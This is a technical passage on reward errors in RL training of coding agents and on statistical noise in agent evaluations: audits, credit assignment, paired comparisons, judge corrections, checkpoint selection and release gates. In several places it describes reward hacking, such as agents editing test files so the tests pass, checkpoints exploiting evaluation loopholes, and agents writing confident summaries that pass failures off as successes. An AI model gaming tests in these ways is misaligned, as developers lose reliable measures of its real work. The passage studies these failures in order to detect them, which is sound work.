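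A developer can look for unknown exploits by regularly giving a sample of rewarded rollouts to a grader that is too expensive to use every time, such as an expert or a much larger set of tests. If an exploit appears in 3% of rewarded rollouts, a random sample of 100 will include it 95% of the time. The audits have to be frequent. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, an exploit took over within about 50 steps, so an audit every 100 steps could have come too late.

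The audited scores could also correct the reward directly. If the developer audits a random share g of all rollouts, and z is 1 for an audited rollout and 0 for any other, the reward

$$r + \frac{z}{g}\,(y - r)$$

equals the intended reward y on average, whatever pattern the grader's errors follow. With g = 10%, an exploit keeps its reward of 1 if it escapes the audit and gets 1 − 10 = −9 if it doesn't. Over ten such rollouts, nine rewards of 1 and one of −9 add up to zero. Unlike the corrections based on error rates, this removes the incentive to exploit the cheap grader, at least on average. The price is a much more erratic update, so it would need large batches and a training method that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. The policy could still exploit any error that the expensive grader shares.

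### Rewarding each attempt separately

Even an accurate score can reward the wrong part of an agent's work. Suppose a coding agent submits a broken repair, reads the test results and then submits a working one. If both attempts receive the final reward, the broken repair is rewarded as if it had worked.

In FC-SWE, Liufu and colleagues score each attempt separately. The software starts eight rollouts for every task. When one fails, it restores the repository and starts a second attempt, giving the model the failed patch and the test output. The failed attempt keeps its score of 0 even if the second one scores 1. FC-SWE then compares each attempt's score with the average score of all the other attempts on the same task.

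On the test tasks, a model trained with ordinary GRPO repaired 15.7% of its failures at the second attempt. A shared reward would have credited the repaired first attempts even though they failed, a false-positive rate of about 16%. The error would be systematic because it would favor first attempts that fail in ways that are easy to repair.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,518 repository problems and evaluated it on SWE-bench Verified:

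| Model | Solved at the first attempt | Solved within two attempts | Failures repaired at the second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.9% | 36.3% | 11.6% |
| GRPO | 38.9% | 48.5% | 15.7% |
| FC-SWE | 41.7% | 52.8% | 19.0% |

Each figure is an average of three evaluations. FC-SWE also used more computing time per training step. At a first-attempt success rate of 40%, it runs about 13 rollouts per task, compared with eight for GRPO. The gain therefore reflects the extra rollouts and learning from failures, as well as the separate rewards. The two-attempt scores depend on showing the agent the results of the grading tests, which a user with a new bug usually can't provide.

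### Rewarding single steps

Li and colleagues estimate the value of individual steps. Their method selects up to four steps in a rollout, preferring those where the model was uncertain and those that changed files. For each step, it restores the sandbox to the moment before the step, has the agent take a different action, and lets it continue to the end. The step's advantage is the score of the original rollout minus the score of the alternative. The step gets +1 if the original succeeds and the alternative fails, and 0 if both succeed, so unnecessary steps earn no credit.

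Comparing a step with only one alternative gives a rough estimate of the step's effect. Suppose the step has no effect, and the agent succeeds 40% of the time either way. The two scores will still differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), and the step will be wrongly credited with +1 or −1. These errors average out over many rollouts.

Despite this, the method worked better than ordinary GRPO on a 14-billion-parameter coding agent. Li and colleagues trained the agent three times with each method and measured an average score on SWE-bench Verified of 41.7%, compared with 36.4% for GRPO. The agent solved 23.9% of problems in all eight attempts, compared with 18.7% under GRPO. Replaying the steps increased the computing time from 188 to 321 GPU-hours, but giving GRPO the same computing time raised its score only to 36.7%.

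The advantage depends on replays that take little compute. In a smaller experiment with a fixed amount of compute, the method scored 36.2% and GRPO scored 33.4%. When the researchers made each replay use four times as much compute, the method's score fell to 33.2%. An agent that works in a live customer database or sends real emails can't go back to an earlier state.

More precise credit assignment also doesn't protect against a bad grader. If an agent edits the test file at one step and the tests then pass, the alternative without that edit will probably fail, so the method credits this exploit with the full +1.

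## Measuring an agent's success rate precisely enough

If an agent solves 70% of 500 test tasks before retraining and 72% after, the retrained version may be better, it may have had a lucky run, or the 500 tasks may happen to suit it. Running both versions again reduces the effect of lucky runs but not of the choice of tasks. Neither more runs nor more tasks will correct a sandbox or judge that is biased towards one version. The measurements below come mostly from agents, but researchers have tried the general statistical methods for correcting a judge's verdicts mainly on other kinds of output.

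### Luck in the run and luck in the tasks

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of uncertainty. *Prediction noise* is the variation in a score when the same agent attempts the same tasks again. *Data noise* is the variation from testing on only a sample of the tasks the developer cares about. A different set of 500 equally suitable tasks would give a different score even if the agent always did the same thing on a given task.

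Let p be the agent's chance of solving a particular task in one attempt. By the law of total variance, the variance of a single pass-or-fail result on a randomly chosen task is

$$\underbrace{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p)}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{E[\,p(1-p)\,]}_{\text{prediction}}$$

where p̄ is the average of p over all tasks. For an agent with an average of 70%, the total is always 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the agent has a 70% chance on every task, all of this is prediction noise. If it always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest, all of it is data noise.

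A hypothetical agent between these extremes might have a data variance of 0.13 and a prediction variance of 0.08. One run on 500 tasks gives a standard error of √(0.21/500), or 2.0 percentage points. Averaging over K runs divides only the prediction variance by K, so even unlimited runs leave a standard error of √(0.13/500), or 1.6 points. This remaining error matters to a developer, who usually wants to know how the agent will do on its users' tasks, but it wouldn't matter to someone who cared only about those 500 tasks.

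Many developers estimate the noise by running an evaluation several times and taking the standard deviation of the scores. This misses data noise and gives a poor estimate of prediction noise, because each run provides only one score. Estimating prediction noise from the variation on each task separately is much more precise. In Wang's simulation with 100 tasks and five runs, this made the variance of the estimate about 500 times smaller.

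### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

If two agents each have a 70% success rate and a developer treats their scores as independent, the variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √((0.21 + 0.21)/500), or 2.9 points. A difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 5.7 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The two-point gain in the opening example is well below that threshold.

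But when both agents attempt the same tasks, a hard task tends to lower both scores, and this shared effect cancels out if the developer compares the agents task by task. For agents A and B, with n tasks and K runs each, the variance of the difference between their scores is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p_A - p_B) + \frac{V_A + V_B}{K}\right]$$

Here V_A and V_B are the two prediction variances. Only differences between the agents contribute to data noise now. Suppose Var(p_A − p_B) is 0.01, which means that the gap between the agents' chances of success typically varies by about ten percentage points from task to task. With a prediction variance of 0.08 for each agent, the standard errors are:

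| Comparison on 500 tasks | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run each | 2.9 points | 5.7 points |
| Paired, one run each | 1.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Paired, five runs each | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |
| Paired, unlimited runs | 0.4 points | 0.9 points |

Pairing costs nothing beyond saving the result for each task. In this example the two-point gain becomes significant with pairing and five runs.

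Measurements on real models show similar gains. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Wang calculates that the smallest difference a typical unpaired comparison can detect between models that solve half the problems is about 11 points. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers this minimum to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing removes most of the data noise, and averaging then removes most of the noise that is left.

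Wang also compared two coding agents on SWE-bench Verified during their training, which had started from the same checkpoint. With one attempt per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, which isn't significant. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. Data noise was only about a sixth as large as prediction noise, probably because the agents were so similar. Two agents built on unrelated models would differ more from task to task, and averaging would help less.

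Developers who have only one run and no task-level results can roughly estimate the standard error of a paired difference between two models of similar ability by using the standard error of one model's own score. Wang found that the two are close across many benchmarks. For a score of 70% on 500 tasks, the estimate is about 2.0 points, not far from the 1.8 in the invented case.

When Var(p_A − p_B) is estimated from a few runs, leftover prediction noise in the observed success rates on each task makes the agents look more different than they are. In the invented case with five runs, the variance of the observed differences would be 0.01 + 0.16/5 = 0.042, about four times the true value. The correction is to estimate the prediction variance separately and subtract its share. In Wang's test on a mathematics benchmark with five samples per question, the uncorrected estimate had a relative error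 of about 70%, and adding more questions didn't help.

A statistically significant difference can be too small to matter, because with enough attempts even a tenth of a point becomes significant. Where a reliable checker can pick out the correct answers, pass@k matters more than average success. In Wang's example, a model with a 10% chance of solving each problem per attempt eventually reaches a higher pass@k than a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest.

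### How much coding agents vary from run to run

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured prediction noise directly in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 60,000 rollouts in total. *Temperature* controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely one. The table gives the average success rate and the standard deviation between runs.

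| Model and harness | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

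The gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. A team that ran its old agent once and its new agent once could therefore report a gain of several points even if the two agents were identical.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't lower any of the six standard deviations. The abstract gives the standard deviation at temperature zero as more than 1.5 points, but the six values range from 1.0 to 1.8. Each is estimated from ten runs and has an error of roughly a quarter of its value, so the apparent increases over the usual temperature may be chance.

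A model's output varies between runs at temperature zero because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests they process at the same time. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token can then differ. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, two runs typically diverged at the 56th token at temperature zero and at the fifth token at the usual temperature.

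On one task, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django's Paginator class. Two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. In one run, the model then planned to search for the class, looked in only one file, and put the method in the wrong place. In the other, it planned to check the source code, searched the whole directory, and solved the task.

These standard deviations also show how much of the total variance comes from prediction noise. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to a prediction variance of 500 × 0.015² = 0.11, about half of the total of 0.23. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the share is about a quarter. Because the share varies a good deal between agents, a developer should measure it for the agent in question.

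### Why reruns can't detect every small gain

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs a comparison needs. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference, each agent needs about

$$2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs for an 80% chance of finding a difference that is significant at the 5% level. With the median σ of 1.5 points, this comes to 9 runs for a two-point difference and 36 runs for a one-point difference. A difference of ten points needs only one run.

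But the formula includes only prediction noise, so it applies only to differences on those particular 500 tasks. To make a claim about tasks in general, the developer has to add the data noise. If Var(p_A − p_B) is 0.01, as in the invented case, nine runs detect a two-point difference 67% of the time rather than 80%. For a one-point difference, 36 runs give a 42% chance of detection, and even unlimited runs give only 61%, so the developer would need more tasks to reach 80%.

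More tasks are always at least as good as more runs for the same number of rollouts. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, show this with a fixed budget of B rollouts per agent, so that n × K = B. Applied to a paired comparison, the variance becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_A - p_B)}{n} + \frac{V_A + V_B}{B}$$

Since B is fixed, only the first term depends on how the developer divides the budget, and it shrinks as n grows. For a single agent whose data variance is five times its prediction variance, Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each.

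The benefit of using more tasks instead of more runs per task depends on how similar the agents are. In the invented case, 2,500 rollouts per agent give a standard error of 0.92 points with 500 tasks and five runs each, and 0.82 points with 2,500 tasks and one run each. That reduction would hardly justify building 2,000 new tasks, each with a sandbox and tests. If Var(p_A − p_B) were 0.10, because the agents used different models or harnesses, the standard errors would be 1.62 and 1.02 points, and the extra tasks would be much more valuable.

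Adding tasks improves precision less if the new tasks resemble the old ones. Suppose a benchmark has 25 repositories with 20 tasks each, and the results on tasks from the same repository have a correlation of 0.05. The variance is then 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times what the formulas above give, so the 500 tasks provide about as much information as 256 independent ones. Wang omits this correction but acknowledges that it could be important.

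These limits also apply to small benchmarks of hard tasks. Wang notes that Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100 tasks, which gives a standard error of at least 5 points for an agent that tries each task once and solves half. Lucky guesses are unlikely on hard tasks, so a first success on a problem nobody expected an agent to solve is informative by itself. But once agents solve a fair share of the tasks, comparing their scores takes as large a sample as it would with easier tasks.

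### What the intraclass correlation measures

Mustahsan and colleagues propose that developers report the *intraclass correlation* next to the success rate. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{data variance}}{\text{data variance} + \text{prediction variance}}$$

An ICC of 1 means the agent always gets the same result on a given task, and an ICC of 0 means its results vary only by chance, regardless of the task. The invented agent above has an ICC of 0.13/0.21 = 0.62.

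Researchers tested agents on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for reasoning and tool use, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires an agent to find and combine facts from several documents. They ran most agents 64 times on each question. The model o4-mini judged the answers against reference answers, and runs longer than 120 seconds counted as wrong. On GAIA, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) ranged from 0.30 to 0.77.

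Treating reruns as new tasks makes a success rate look more precise than it is. In the repeated runs, GPT-5 with web search was correct in 54.2% of 5,504 attempts at the 86 medium-difficulty GAIA questions, with 64 attempts per question. A formula early in Mustahsan and colleagues' paper counts every attempt as independent, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.3 points. Their results table gives ±9.3 points, which is the right size because repeated attempts at the same question provide little information about how the agent would do on other questions.

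The paper also argues that a developer should trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too. This rule is hard to justify from the paper's data. The table compares two agents on the 26 hardest GAIA questions and on FRAMES. The last two columns are calculated from the reported ICC and variance between questions.

| Benchmark and agent, with web search | Success rate | ICC | Prediction variance | Standard error of one run from prediction noise |
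|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, hardest level: GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.043 | 4.1 points |
| GAIA, hardest level: GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.094 | 6.0 points |
| FRAMES: GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 0.063 | 3.5 points |
| FRAMES: GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 0.089 | 4.2 points |

GPT-5's results varied more than GPT-4o's on both benchmarks, yet its ICC was higher on GAIA and lower on FRAMES. GPT-4o failed almost all of the hardest GAIA questions, so its results hardly differed from question to question and its ICC was low. GPT-5 solved some questions reliably and others never, which raised its ICC even though its results on a given question also varied more. The ICC therefore depends on the mix of tasks as much as on the agent. Prediction variance is a better measure of how far a score could move on a rerun, and developers who care about consistency for users can measure pass^k.

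### When a bigger machine raises the score

Reruns average out an error only if it changes from one run to the next. A sandbox with too little memory affects every run in the same way. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures how large this effect can be by running Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The benchmark specifies the processing power and memory for each task. The strictest setting gave the sandbox exactly that amount and shut it down as soon as it used more. The next four allowed progressively more, and the last had no limit.

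| Resource limit | Rollouts lost to infrastructure errors | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as specified | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | No significant change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Giving agents up to three times the specified resources prevented crashes but didn't raise the score by more than chance could explain, because most of the agents that had crashed were failing anyway. Above that level, the crash rate fell by another 1.6 percentage points while the success rate rose by almost 4, so at least 2 points of the gain must have come from something other than fewer crashes. With more memory, agents could install large packages or run demanding test suites, so approaches that had been impossible began to work.

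The limit therefore affects what the benchmark measures. On one task, which involves fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network, some agents begin by installing a standard set of data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the sandbox runs out of memory before they have written any code for the task. Other agents write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in functions and succeed. Raising the limit shifts the advantage from agents that use few resources to agents that make good use of many, so it can change which of two agents scores higher even when both run on identical machines.

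The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic tested 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic gives no significance test. If the prediction variance were the same as in the invented case, the standard error would be about 0.8 points, so chance alone could plausibly produce a difference this large. But the score rose steadily as memory increased, and SWE-bench tasks need less memory than Terminal-Bench tasks, so a small effect is believable.

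Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify two amounts of resources for each task, one that the sandbox is guaranteed and a higher one at which it is shut down. The gap should be wide enough to absorb brief spikes in memory use but narrow enough to leave the score unchanged. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, an upper limit of three times the specification met both conditions. Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, perhaps because model services respond more slowly when they are busy, but it hasn't measured the effect. Spreading runs over several days would average out such changes. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than three points until developers document and match their setups.

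### Correcting a judge's pass rate

As in training, a judge with a false-positive rate a and a false-negative rate b passes a share a + Jθ of the rollouts on average, where θ is the true success rate. Solving for θ gives the backward correction again, now applied to the pass rate as a whole:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\text{observed pass rate} - a}{J}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. Suppose a judge passes 62% of rollouts, with a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%. Then J is 1 − 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.7, and the corrected success rate is (0.62 − 0.10)/0.7, or about 74%.

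The correction removes the bias but widens the confidence interval. Dividing by J enlarges the sampling error, here by a factor of 1.43. The error rates themselves are also estimates, usually from a sample of rollouts that people have labelled. When the developer takes this into account, the variance becomes approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\Big[\mathrm{Var}(\text{observed rate}) + (1-\theta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat a) + \theta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat b)\Big]$$

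Suppose the judge scored one attempt at each of 500 tasks, and people labelled 200 other rollouts by the same agent, chosen at random, of which 149 were successes and 51 were failures:

| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 62% | 58–66% |
| Corrected, if the error rates were known exactly | 74% | 68–80% |
| Corrected, with error rates estimated from the 200 labels | 74% | 65–84% |
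| The 200 human labels alone | 74% | 68–80% |
| Human labels and judge combined | 74% | 69–79% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest, but it excludes the true value. The corrected estimate is less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone, so a developer who already has a random sample of human labels for this agent gains nothing by applying the correction.

The last row uses PPI++, a method that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares with the correction. It starts from the success rate among the labelled rollouts and adjusts it according to whether the judge passes more or fewer of the unlabelled ones:

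$$\hat\theta = \bar y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,\big(\hat p_{\text{unlabelled}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}}\big)$$

Here ȳ is the success rate according to human labels, the two p̂ are the judge's pass rates, and λ is a weight that minimizes the variance. An unreliable judge gets a weight near zero, so it barely affects the estimate. PPI++ needs new human labels for every agent, whereas a developer can reuse one set of judge error rates for many agents if the judge errs equally often on all of them.

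The Rogan–Gladen correction works badly when J is small. At J = 0.2, it multiplies every sampling error by five. It can also give impossible answers. If the estimated false-positive rate is 10% and the judge passes only 8% of rollouts, the corrected success rate is negative. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that, at a minimum, the judge must pass successes more often than failures.

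In the example, most of the uncertainty about the judge comes from the false-negative rate because most rollouts are successes, so labelling more successes would narrow the interval more than labelling more failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a procedure that divides the labelling effort this way. When the results come in clusters, a developer can calculate the interval by simulation instead. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether reviewers of scientific papers had made similar points. It redrew the papers and the judge's error rates 10,000 times, applied the correction each time, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The same procedure would work for an agent benchmark, with repositories in place of papers.

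### A stable judge can still be wrong

Rerunning a judge shows whether its verdicts are stable but not whether they are correct. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 258 tasks in which an agent must extract information from images and act on it with software tools. Claude 4.5 Sonnet judges the rollouts. The standard deviation of the scores was below 1.3 points, both across repeated judgings of the same rollouts and across repeated rollouts.

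Three experts then labeled 100 rollouts. The experts passed 44 of them by majority vote, while the judge passed only 34. The judge wrongly passed 2 of the 56 failures, so it must have rejected 12 of the 44 successes. Its false-positive rate was 3.6%, its false-negative rate was 27% and its J was 0.69. On this sample, the judge underestimated the success rate by ten percentage points, several times the variation between reruns.

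Ma and colleagues therefore regard their reported success rates as lower bounds. The best agent, Claude 4.5 Opus, scored 48.8%. If the judge's error rates were the same for Opus as in the sample, its true success rate would be about 65%. But the 95% interval is wide, from about 50% to 81%, mainly because the false-negative rate was estimated from only 44 successes.

An agent can also have many faults even when a judge flags none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied agents that handle transactions for real customers and found that a judge detected only about a fifth of the known types of fault. If the judge also detected a fifth of individual faults and flagged none in 200 messages, the true fault rate could still be as high as 7.5%. The paper argues that, without independent human labels, a flagged rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate, because the share of faults the judge detects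 is unknown.

### Ranking agents with a noisy judge

A developer who only wants to know which of two agents is better may not need to correct the scores. If the judge has the same error rates for both, the expected difference between their pass rates is

$$J\,(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

As long as J is above zero, the better agent gets the higher score on average. Suppose agent A succeeds 74% of the time and agent B 70%. A judge that passes 10% of failed rollouts and rejects 20% of successful ones will, on average, pass 61.8% of A's rollouts and 59.0% of B's. The difference shrinks from 4 points to 2.8, so detecting it takes about twice as many rollouts by the 1/J² rule.

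In *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents*, a post for the software company TensorZero, Mishler tested how well LLM judges rank agents. For each of five tasks, Mishler compared 25 agents with different models and prompts, using 50 rollouts per agent, and checked the judge's ranking against a programmatic score. On the word game Wordle, the judge's scores for single rollouts correlated at 0.41 with the true results, but its average scores for whole agents correlated at 0.96.

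| Task | Share of pairs in which the judge favoured the better agent |
|---|---|
| Gridworld | 97% |
| Wordle | 87% |
| Extracting names from text | 82% |
| Extracting terms from confidentiality agreements | 64% |
| Business management | 64% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On the last two tasks, the judge chose the worse agent in more than a third of the pairs. These figures probably overstate how well the judges would do in a release decision, because agents with different models and prompts can differ widely, and large differences are easy to detect. A new checkpoint usually differs much less from the old one.

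The judge can rank the agents in the wrong order if it treats them differently. Suppose agent B writes confident summaries that make its failures look like successes, so the judge passes 25% of those failures instead of 10%. B's pass rate rises to 0.25 + 0.55 × 0.70 = 63.5%, above A's 61.8%, although A is still the better agent. More rollouts would make the developer more certain of the wrong ranking. As Mishler explains, the ranking is safe only if the judge's bias in favour of the worse agent is smaller than the true difference between the agents.

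There are good reasons to expect such biases. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) notes that earlier research found that the order of two answers, their length, and which family of models wrote them influence which one a judge chooses. Training can also create such a bias between two versions of the same agent if the judge that supplied the reward also scores the evaluation.

A developer can test for this by labelling rollouts from both agents and comparing the judge's error rates, but small samples reveal only large differences. With 50 labelled failures per agent, a difference between false-positive rates of 10% and 25% would be statistically significant only about half the time. The developer can also repeat the ranking with other judges. When Ma and colleagues rescored their rollouts with judges from two other model families, the ranking of the agents barely changed, and they found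 no sign that Claude 4.5 Sonnet favoured Claude models. Such agreement makes a bias toward one model family unlikely, but it can't rule out a weakness that all the judges share.

### When the scoring rule outweighs the sampling error

Sometimes the developer has to decide what counts as a success, and that decision can change the result more than sampling noise does. Suppose an agent attempts 500 tasks. It solves 300 properly, fails 125, and passes the tests on the other 75 by a shortcut that the instructions neither allowed nor prohibited. Its success rate is 60% if the shortcuts count as failures, 71% if the developer leaves those attempts out, and 75% if they count as successes. The standard error of each figure is only about two percentage points.

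In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, published an extreme example of how much the scoring rule can change a result. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours under one scoring rule, 71 hours under another and more than 270 hours under a third. More runs would make each estimate more precise but wouldn't show which rule to use.

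## Choosing checkpoints and deciding releases on noisy scores

Teams often pick the checkpoint with the highest score and believe that score, or compare each new version only with the one before it. Both habits lead to bad decisions even when every score is right on average. The problems follow from arithmetic, so they affect agents as much as any other software. The best-documented failures come from a deployed coding agent and the models behind it, but changes to the surrounding software caused them, not reinforcement learning.

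### What a wrong decision costs

Evaluations during training help a developer decide whether to continue the run. Later evaluations help the developer decide which checkpoint to keep, whether to release it and, after release, whether to return to the previous version.

| Decision | Cost of favouring a worse version | Cost of rejecting a better one |
|---|---|---|
| Continue training | Computing time, until a later evaluation shows the problem | A promising run ends early |
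| Pick a checkpoint | The gap between two candidates, often small | The same |
| Release | Users get worse work until somebody notices | Users wait longer for an improvement |
| Roll back | The harm continues | Users lose an improvement for a while |

Random errors matter least during training, because another evaluation soon follows and the trend is more informative than any one score. A loophole present in both training and evaluation is more dangerous because it makes the trend misleading. Errors that affect all candidates equally don't change which checkpoint scores highest, but they matter when a release depends on an absolute standard, such as a maximum rate of unauthorized actions. A rollback restores a version whose behaviour the developer already knows, so fairly weak evidence can justify one.

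Many developers use a *release gate*, a rule that lets a new version go to users only if its evaluation results meet stated conditions. How well a gate works depends on the tests it uses.

### Tests of new ability and tests for regressions

Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations recommends two kinds of test suite. A *capability* suite contains tasks the agent still mostly fails, which leaves room for improvement. A *regression* suite contains tasks it already handles, so its pass rate should be close to 100% and any fall is a warning. Once the agent passes nearly all of a capability suite, those tasks can move to the regression suite.

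Regression suites are also more sensitive to some kinds of damage, because results vary much less when the agent almost always succeeds. Suppose a new bug ruins 3% of rollouts, whatever the task. On 500 tasks that the agent used to solve 99% of the time, the success rate drops to 96%, a fall of about three standard errors. On 500 tasks that it used to solve 70% of the time, the rate drops to 67.9%, or only 0.7 standard errors. Both figures assume one run per version and no pairing.

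A developer should measure the baseline again after tasks graduate to the regression suite. A task that the agent solves 90% of the time has a 43% chance of passing eight times out of eight, so some tasks graduate by luck, and an unchanged agent will score a little lower on the next run.

A test suite that the agent always passes can't show improvement. Qodo, a code-review company, was initially unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because its one-shot coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks. A low score can be just as misleading. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. The grader rejected 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…, some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. A developer relying on the first score might have rejected a very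 capable model.

The tests also have to cover cases where a behaviour is needed and cases where it isn't. Anthropic's team tested web search with questions that need a search and questions that don't, because an agent that searches for everything would pass a suite containing only questions that need one. Composer asked too many clarifying questions, and Cursor could have missed this if it had only checked that the agent asked when a request was unclear.

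### Why the best of ten checkpoints disappoints

Suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints that all have a true success rate of 70%, and measures each with a standard error of 1.5 points. Some score above 70% by luck, and the developer picks the highest. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected score of the best of n equal checkpoints is

$$\theta + \sigma\,m_n$$

Here θ is the true success rate, σ is the standard error, and m_n is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten checkpoints, m_n is 1.54, so the winner scores about 72.3%, which is 2.3 points above its true success rate.

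| Equal checkpoints compared | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 2.8 points |
| 50 | 3.4 points |

Published results often contain some of this bias. Du and colleagues, for example, reported their best checkpoint's score of 70.4% on SWE-bench Verified, so part of its lead over the untrained model may be luck.

The remedy is to measure the chosen checkpoint again and report only the new score. The luck that helped it win doesn't carry over to new rollouts, so the second score is right on average. Averaging the two scores would keep half of the bias. The final measurement should also use tasks that weren't used to choose the checkpoint, in case it just happens to suit the old ones.

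A fresh measurement corrects the reported score, not the choice itself. Suppose the checkpoints do differ, and their true success rates have a standard deviation of τ = 1 point. On average, the share of the winner's apparent lead that is real is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{1+2.25} = 31\%$$

The best of ten then scores 2.8 points above the average checkpoint but is really only 0.9 points better. If all the measurement error comes from chance variation between runs, four runs per checkpoint would halve the standard error and raise the real gain to 1.2 points. Rerunning only the three top scorers takes fewer runs. However, if the developer chooses again on the new scores, the winner's score is again biased upward, by 1.3 points if the three are equally good, so the final winner needs one more measurement.

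Choosing the highest score also favours checkpoints that cheat. If one checkpoint in ten has learned to exploit a loophole in the evaluation tests, it may well score highest, and rerunning the same tests will reproduce that score. Someone has to use a different grader or read the rollouts to find the exploit. Anthropic doesn't take evaluation scores at face value until someone has examined the evaluation and read some of the rollouts.

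### How small losses get past a gate

Suppose a gate blocks any version that scores more than 2 points below the current one, and the standard error of the measured difference is 1.5 points. The gate blocks a version that is truly half a point worse only if noise adds more than 1.5 points, or one standard error, to the measured drop. This happens 16% of the time, so the worse version passes 84% of the time. The gate would block a version as good as the current one 9% of the time, so it barely distinguishes between the two.

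If every release is half a point worse than the last, ten releases cost 5 points. A comparison with the version before the first of these releases would catch the total loss about 98% of the time:

| Releases, each half a point worse | Total true fall | Chance of a block when compared with the previous version | Chance of a block when compared with the fixed older version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | 16% | 16% |
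| 4 | 2.0 points | 16% | 50% |
| 7 | 3.5 points | 16% | 84% |
| 10 | 5.0 points | 16% | 98% |

The chance that the first gate passes ten such versions in a row is 18%. But when the gate blocks a version, the team trains another candidate, and if that one is also half a point worse, it again has an 84% chance of passing. Ten releases would take about twelve candidates on average.

Cursor's training of Composer produced a new version every five hours, and at that rate ten releases take about two days. A gate that runs this often would also block about three equally good versions a week. Cursor hasn't reported a loss of this kind, but small losses can add up faster when releases are this frequent.

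A stricter release rule can reject good versions and still let small losses accumulate. Suppose the developer releases a version only when 95% confident that the true fall is under 2 points. With a standard error of 1.5, the new version would have to score about half a point higher than the old one, and an equally good version would fail 62% of the time. Nine times as many rollouts could reduce the standard error to 0.5, and an equally good version would then pass 99% of the time. A version half a point worse would still pass 91% of the time, because the rule allows any fall under 2 points. Such losses can add up over several releases, so the developer also needs to compare each new version with a fixed older one.

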